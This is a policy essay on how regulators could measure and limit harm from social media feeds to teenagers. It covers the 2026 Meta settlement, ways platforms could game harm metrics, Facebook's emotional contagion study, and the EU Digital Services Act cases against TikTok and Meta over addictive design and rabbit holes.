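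In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to settle the claims of 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement provides for an outside auditor with access to raw data, internal documents and staff. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor together. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

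This gives an outsider more power than European law does. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms assess their own risks each year, and each platform picks and pays an outside auditor to review what it has done. Scott and Jahangir (2026) try to make this process easier to follow in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

The settlement does much less about who chooses the measure. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, point out that it defines harmful experiences as "behaviors that violate Meta's Community Standards". By that definition, an auditor could find no harmful experiences in a girl's feed full of permitted weight-loss videos. The auditor must publish a yearly summary, but Meta can keep out whatever it considers confidential, and the audits may end after five years. In Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark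 Meta Settlement* (2026), the law professor Matthew Lawrence saw "no real disclosure of harm" in the agreement, though he had spent only an hour with it.

Meta (2026) also announced an independent foundation that would study teenagers' well-being with data from users who consent. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack could find nothing in the settlement that requires Meta to create it. If Meta does, the foundation's value will depend on whether its researchers can ask for new experiments or only receive records.

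### Who decides what counts

If a new feed made teenagers laugh more and sleep less, a company free to choose its measure would report satisfaction, and every figure it published could be accurate. Lubin and Gilbert don't want companies to make that choice, because they think companies have reasons to avoid measuring anything but growth. Even if a company adopts their framework voluntarily, they want outsiders to approve the metrics and review the results.

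They would start with harms people already agree on. Lost sleep is a strong candidate, because parents of all political views want their children to sleep. But even a widely supported measure can suit most people and fail some. For a gay teenager in a small town, the hours online may be the best part of the day, and a rule that counted less time on the app as an improvement would treat her isolation as a success.

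One way to hear from such groups is to ask them what they value. Stray, Halevy and colleagues combined four existing lists of values and risks for their synthesis on human values in recommenders, and added items from feminist ethics and African philosophy. They then asked about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and campaigners, to rate the values for different kinds of recommender and discuss them in small groups. They didn't aim for a universal list, and they describe conflicts that no list can settle. One person's free expression can make others feel unsafe, and inferring that a user is ill might help her but invades her privacy. The participants were professionals, and some of the paper's authors worked for Meta, Google and Spotify.

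Randomly chosen citizens would be more representative. In 2022 Meta and Stanford researchers brought together some 6,000 people from 32 countries online to deliberate about bullying in virtual reality, so such panels can work on a large scale, but Meta picked the topic. A legislature could instead name the outcomes that matter, let independent experts choose the questionnaire, and have both choices reviewed by a citizens' panel that included heavy users and teenagers.

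Stray and colleagues suspect that nobody can build a system that avoids bad outcomes without also defining good ones, because the software needs something to aim for. If so, a regulator who limits harm will also influence what feeds are for. Lubin and Gilbert would answer that the company keeps its own aim and only has to respect a limit, as a driver obeys a speed limit whatever the destination. That works if the limit rarely applies, but a company that is always close to the limit will in practice design its feed around it.

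### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a regulator allows a feed to lower users' mood by at most 0.05 SD compared with a holdout group. A new version leaves daytime mood unchanged but lowers mood after 11 p.m., when a quarter of all use takes place, by 0.3 SD. A survey spread evenly over all use would measure an average drop of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 SD, and the feed would fail. If the company sends the survey only in the afternoon, when users are most content, it will find no difference and the feed will pass. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because both groups are surveyed only in the afternoon. The company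 could defend the timing by saying that late surveys would keep people awake.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If a team tries 30 versions of a survey prompt and keeps the one with the best scores, the survey will drift towards reaching satisfied users at good moments. A ranking model that learns to raise survey scores might also do so by showing something cheerful just before the question.

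| Measure | How the score could improve without any benefit to users |
|---|---|
| Mood survey | Ask when users are most content |
| Reports of bullying | Make the report button harder to find |
| Share of users who are depressed | Let unhappy users leave, then survey those who remain |
| Time on the app after midnight | Move the same hours of use to the early evening |
| Speed of replies to reports | Send an automatic reply |

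The last row is close to a real obligation. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. If an automatic acknowledgement counted as a response, Meta could meet that target without reading any of the reports.

Using several measures makes them harder to game, because a trick that improves one often leaves another unchanged or makes it worse. For example, hiding the report button lowers the number of reports but not the number of teenagers who say in a survey that they were bullied. However, using more measures also produces more false alarms and requires collecting more data.

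In an independent survey, an outside evaluator rather than the company would pick the people, the hours and the wording. The company would supply only a coded list of who had which version, and that list would need checking too. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A platform that knew which accounts the evaluator would survey could likewise give them a gentler feed. The evaluator should therefore draw the sample after people have used the feed.

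Rotating the measures keeps the company from knowing in advance which ones will count. If a regulator draws three of 12 measures at random each year, a company that has learned to game three of them has a one in 220 chance that the draw picks exactly those. But results from different measures are hard to compare from year to year, so a regulator would probably keep one or two fixed and rotate the rest.

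### Consent and the emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether emotions spread through a network, and published the results in 2014. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Whenever users in one group loaded their feeds, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Comparison groups lost posts at random at matching rates.

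The researchers then counted emotional words in what these people wrote, with about 155,000 people in each group. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. Effects this small can be detected only in a very large sample, and their meaning is uncertain. Counting words from a list can score "not happy" as positive, and someone who writes less cheerfully may be fitting in with her friends without feeling any worse.

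The experiment drew a large protest despite its small effect. Kramer and his co-authors had written that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data policy, but *Forbes* found that the policy hadn't mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused.

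Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, defended such experiments. She argued that Facebook changed its ranking all the time, and that when a company makes a change for everyone without a comparison, it imposes the change on more people and learns less. She used the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object only to the comparison. In 2019 she and her colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 people. Participants often judged it inappropriate to test two policies against each other, even when they found either policy acceptable for everybody. She and other ethicists had warned in 2014 that the outcry would drive this kind of research underground. Buffone's account suggests that leaks can have the same result.

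By this reasoning, a safety holdout needs no more consent than any product test. Both groups get a version that the company was willing to give everyone, and the holdout only adds a check on whether it harms them. Facebook's researchers, by contrast, removed cheerful posts to see whether people would write more gloomily.

The case for treating safety tests differently from ordinary product tests is that the testers suspect harm and collect more sensitive data. An engineer trying a new button expects no harm, but an evaluator who thinks a feed may be depressing girls needs a better justification for leaving half of them on it for a year to be sure. In medicine, an independent board monitors a trial's results and can stop it early, and a platform trial could have one too. Questions about depression also produce records that a click test doesn't, such as a 14-year-old's report that she feels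 hopeless nearly every day. The company or evaluator then has to decide whether to act on it, and she is too young to consent to the study on her own.

Asking everyone's permission before assigning them to a feed would meet these concerns but damage the experiment, because few people would agree, as in Meta's 2020 studies. Instead, the assignment and the survey could follow different consent rules. The company would tell all users that it compares versions of the feed and let them opt out before anyone is assigned to a version, which keeps the comparison fair. It would ask permission separately for health questions, and also ask parents for minors. Users would know that experiments take place but not which version they had, so they would have less reason to expect to feel better or worse.

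## Can a duty to reduce harm be enforced without a number? The European cases

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the dangers their services create. EU law doesn't set a maximum level of harm for a feed, and it doesn't require platforms to run holdout experiments. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA duties, accused TikTok and Meta of breaching them. The outcome will do much to settle whether a regulator can police a feed's effects without saying how large an effect is too large.

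### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. TikTok has 170 million. In Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), the legal scholars Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt explain what the two articles demand. Under Article 34, a company must assess every year the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. The law lists four groups of risk:

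- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including children's rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being

Effects in the last three groups may be actual or foreseeable, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for injuries. The company must also consider how its recommender system influences each risk. Article 35 then requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as changing a feature or the recommender, against the risks it has found. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

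The law is partly outcome-based, because the risks it covers are effects on people and the measures against them have to work. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". A company can't comply by adding a reminder to take a break if the reminder changes nothing.

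But a company breaks the law by assessing or reducing a risk badly, whatever the amount of harm. A platform that had studied the problem properly and taken reasonable steps could comply even if its users were becoming more depressed, while one that had never looked could be in breach even if its users were well. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a management rule that contains a performance test, though the test has no numerical threshold.

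### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok, which are formal accusations that a company can answer before any decision. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok hadn't properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations could harm its users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Its safeguards also looked weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

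An EU official told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that companies must use the best scientific evidence when they assess risks, and that investigators had found serious shortcomings in several of TikTok's reports. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

The Commission made much the same accusation against Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. It said Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how reels and stories could encourage compulsive use (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It also said teenagers could easily dismiss even the time-management tools that Meta switches on for them by default. The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".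 Meta may examine the Commission's file and reply in writing.

Neither finding states how many minutes at night are too many. The Commission doesn't need a figure to argue that a reminder anyone can swipe away does very little, and company records that emerged in American lawsuits support that argument. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares those records with the risk reports that the companies file under the DSA. Many of the main safety tools were each used by fewer than 2% of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would ignore its optional break reminders. If 2% of minors used a tool and it cut their time by a quarter, the average time across all minors would fall by half a percent, or 36 seconds out of two hours.

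TikTok did have a number for its screen-time tools, but it was an upper limit. Its leaders at first required that a new tool reduce use by no more than 5%, or six minutes out of two hours. Chapman and Steinberg call the American evidence emerging and incomplete, and plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to pick the worst documents. Still, the records show that both companies measured what their tools did, while the DSA reports mostly list the tools and leave out the results.

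### The November case

On 6 November the European Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes". Its complaint, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, is that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

The EU's case against TikTok is the closest any regulator has come to acting on an exposure pattern. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that the investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials gave examples such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" videos, which can look harmless one at a time. The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts.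 They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users explicitly ask for rather than on implicit signals such as how long they watch. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) adds that TikTok would have to test its algorithm regularly, though the Commission's press release doesn't explain how. These remedies regulate means, specifying what the feed should learn from without limiting how much repetition it may produce.

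TikTok said that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented how the platform works. Outsiders can't yet check who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Other companies therefore can't run the same test on themselves.

### How TikTok arrived at "Medium"

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok's 2025 risk report uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on one theme. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that watching such videos repeatedly may harm well-being even if each one complies with its rules, and that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what a user sees.

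TikTok didn't rate this danger separately. It placed it in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and gave the whole category one set of ratings:

| Step in TikTok's assessment | Rating |
|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before any safeguards | Medium-High |
| Risk that remains after safeguards | Medium |

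A combined rating can hide a change in any of its parts. If TikTok halved the number of dangerous challenges while its feeds became twice as repetitive, the category could stay at "Medium". The report also gives little information about what the feed shows people after their first sad video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether those videos become more extreme.

The evidence for the final rating is the weakest part. TikTok pointed to its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Even if TikTok removed every such video within a minute of upload, a girl's feed could still fill with permitted videos about loneliness. Isola points out that removal counts don't measure how often the feed repeats a theme in permitted videos.

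TikTok also reported how many people used its tools for controlling the feed, but this doesn't show whether their feeds changed. ECNL (2026), a European centre for civil society law, found that TikTok again rated the remaining risk "Medium" for fundamental rights without publishing the assessment behind the rating.

The Commission can challenge this reasoning without setting a threshold of its own, because it only has to show that the evidence and the conclusion concern different things.

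### What would show that dispersion works

TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is dispersion, which means breaking up runs of similar videos. Software sorts permitted videos by theme and inserts something else if the feed is about to show too many on a sensitive theme. TikTok doesn't specify in its report how many are too many, and says only that it adjusts its tolerance "based on the latest information".

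The tolerance matters a great deal. Suppose a girl watches 200 videos a day, and without dispersion 60 would be about losing weight:

| Dispersion rule | Most weight-loss videos the rule allows in 200 | What she would see |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in a row | 100 | 60 |
| At most one in any five | 40 | 40 |
| At most one in any twenty | 10 | 10 |

A company could truthfully report that it had dispersed her feed under any of these rules, even though the loosest only rearranges the videos. The software also has to recognise the theme. If it misses 30% of the weight-loss videos, the rule won't be applied to 18 of the 60, and she could still see up to 28 a day under the strictest version.

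For Isola, a safeguard is effective if it reduces how often, and for how long, people get harmful runs of recommendations. TikTok could test this from its own records, without a questionnaire. It could leave dispersion off for a random group of users, then compare them with other users on the share of each person's weekly videos that fall on one sensitive theme. It should look at the most exposed users in particular. If 2% of users without dispersion had feeds dominated by such a theme, and dispersion cut this to 1%, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

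TikTok has run an experiment of this kind. According to Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, a confidential company document from 2023 describes how TikTok switched off its protection against filter bubbles for 10% of American users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on daily use and other core metrics. The control group included minors. One was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old whom TikTok randomly assigned to it in January 2022 and who died by suicide the following month.

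In a US Senate letter (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal write that TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos the boy had watched in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. Roughly 73% concerned themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and almost 10% broke TikTok's rules. Removing every rule-breaking video would hardly have changed the mix, because at least 70% of the rest would still have been on those themes.

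His death can't show whether dispersion works, because nobody knows what his feed would have contained with it on. The senators' complaint is also in tension with the Commission's. If dispersion is as ineffective as the Commission believes, withholding it did less damage than the senators suppose. If it works well, TikTok has a better defence against the Commission but a worse one against the senators. Both could still be right, because the software may have changed since 2022. The senators asked for the differences in repetitive exposure between the two groups, which would be the most useful evidence in either dispute.

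The senators called the experiment "depraved", and it's hard to defend leaving children without a protection to measure how much that protection reduced daily use. Comparing users with and without a protection is still necessary. A trial of exposure needs thousands of adults for a few weeks, and someone outside the product team who can stop it. TikTok needed millions of participants only if it wanted to detect very small changes in use.

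### What Amnesty's studies measured

Outside researchers had reported rabbit holes on TikTok well before the Commission acted. Amnesty International published two major studies, in 2023 and 2025. In the first, automated accounts posed as 13-year-olds and lingered on videos about mental health. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos they saw were potentially harmful ones about mental health, about ten times as many as accounts without that interest saw. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026), an Amnesty campaigner recalls that in the second study a child's test account could go in under an hour from a few sad videos to a stream that included suicidal thoughts.

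These studies measured exposure using test accounts, which can't show effects on mood. The researchers also decided how long each account would linger on a video. The ten-fold difference is good evidence that the feed responds strongly to interest in sad videos, but not of how watching them affects real teenagers. Amnesty also spoke to young people and bereaved parents, who said the feed had worsened teenagers' depression and self-harm. Their testimony makes the harm plausible but doesn't show how the same teenagers would have fared on another feed.

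Under the DSA, exposure may be enough. Article 34 covers foreseeable effects, and the Commission can combine studies like Amnesty's with research on how such videos affect vulnerable people. This standard is easier to meet than the measured damage Lubin and Gilbert require. It lets a regulator act sooner, but a company might have to spend heavily to reduce repetition that turns out to be harmless for nearly everyone.

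TikTok disputes the studies and points to its rules and user tools. It could refute the studies more convincingly by publishing how many real 13- to 17-year-olds have feeds like those of the test accounts.

### Is "systemic risk" too vague to punish?

In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan accepts that compulsive design is a serious harm but doubts that the cases are lawful. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an authority may punish someone only for breaking a rule that was clear enough to follow at the time. The DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. A lawyer who read in 2023 that companies must mitigate risks to well-being could hardly have worked out that Instagram had to turn autoplay off by default.

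Morgan adds that the Commission could have fixed this. Article 35(3) lets it issue guidelines on how to reduce particular risks, after a public consultation, but it hasn't issued any on addictive design. The EU's courts haven't supplied a definition either. In a 2025 case that Amazon brought, the General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to borrow the measurable criteria used in financial regulation.

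Official assessments have also been mixed. The first EU overview of systemic risks, from 2025, judged the platforms' measures generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. Months later, the Commission found TikTok's measures ineffective. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, needs to examine the companies' reports more critically.

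In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under another article of the DSA, telling platforms not to expose minors to endless scrolling or autoplaying videos. TikTok and Meta therefore had some notice, at least about minors. The Commission only encouraged platforms to extend these protections to adults, whom the 2026 findings also cover.

EU competition law is a useful precedent. It forbids the "abuse" of a dominant position without listing every abuse. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service, although Google had argued that the theory was new. But competition lawyers can draw on decades of judgments about what counts as abuse, while there are hardly any judgments on the DSA.

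In *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri try to make the terms more precise. They would look for abuse of attention together with a resulting harm to autonomy, health or social participation. Investigators could measure the abuse by time spent, loss of control over time, the content people see and how strongly they react to it. This is an improvement because it tells a company what to record, but the company still wouldn't know how much is too much.

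Vagueness is a bigger problem for the mitigation finding in the November case than for the assessment finding. Article 34 mentions recommender systems, and TikTok had identified repeated viewing as a danger, so it can't easily claim surprise at having to analyse it. It is much harder to judge whether dispersion was "effective" when neither the law nor the Commission has said how much repetition is acceptable. A court could well uphold the finding on assessment and strike down the one on mitigation.

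### Can officials use the duty to steer speech?

American politicians have attacked the DSA as censorship. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, Vice-President JD Vance warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, and Congress has since spoken of a "Foreign Censorship Threat".

The worry has a basis in the text, because Article 34 also covers effects on civic discourse and elections. After Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings over whether TikTok had properly managed the risks to that election. EFF, an American digital rights group, quotes the Commission as focusing on coordinated manipulation of the recommender and on policies for political advertising. Any government can reasonably act against coordinated manipulation. But a less scrupulous official could describe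 an opponent's popularity as a risk to civic discourse. Without a numerical target to meet, a company might demote the opponent's videos to be safe.

In the November case, the Commission replies that it isn't asking TikTok to remove anything. The DSA also counts harm to freedom of expression among the systemic risks, and Article 35 requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures. That protection depends on the quality of the company's assessment, and ECNL found it hard to tell from TikTok's report which rights were affected or how.

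Dispersion still restricts the reach of permitted videos according to their subject. Software that spaces out weight-loss videos may well also restrict a woman's account of her recovery from anorexia. The DSA requires platforms to give an author reasons for a demotion only if they think the post is illegal or against their terms, so she might never learn that her video was demoted. A rule that limited repetition on every subject would spare officials from choosing themes, but it would also interrupt a chess player's feed for no benefit.

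Relying on users' stated preferences means nobody in government has to decide which subjects are harmful. But like letting users choose their ranker, it may miss some of the people in most danger.

These objections are stronger against some uses of the DSA than others. A court could accept the duty to protect minors' health but read the words about civic discourse narrowly. A cap on repetition, with a published list of sensitive themes, would also give officials less room to apply pressure in private than the present wording does.

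### How the cases could end

By mid-November 2026, none of the three findings had led to a final decision, and TikTok had yet to respond formally to the latest. Morgan notes that the Commission took about 17 months to get from preliminary findings against X to a fine. At that pace, decisions would come in July 2027 on TikTok's addictive design, in December 2027 on Meta's and in April 2028 on TikTok's rabbit holes. Appeals could add years. The last decision would come more than four years after the Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024, when a girl who was 13 at the start would be at least 17. The Commission can order interim measures if users face serious harm, but Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that it hasn't used this power against TikTok.

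The Commission can also avoid most of the delay by accepting binding commitments that a company offers and closing the case without a fine. TikTok ended a dispute over its advertising archive this way in December 2025, when it promised to show the full content of each advertisement and update the archive faster. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* sets out the terms. Morgan suspects that the Commission is using the addictive-design findings to start a similar negotiation, and objects that it would take place mostly in private.

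The Commission is trying to replace part of the open duty with a firm rule. Its proposed KIDS Act would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, and officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. This rule is clearer, but a platform could satisfy it by adding one survey question to an otherwise unchanged formula.

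Dittmer wants binding standards that make companies prove compliance with specific evidence. The Commission could achieve part of this under the present law by making each platform set its own numerical target. TikTok might commit, for example, that in any week no more than one minor in a thousand will get over a fifth of their videos from a published list of sensitive themes. It would report the actual figure every quarter and let an outside auditor check it against the raw records. The company would know what it had promised, and researchers could argue that the promise was too weak. The main danger is that a platform would set a lax target, though a lax public target is easier to challenge than a rating of "Medium".
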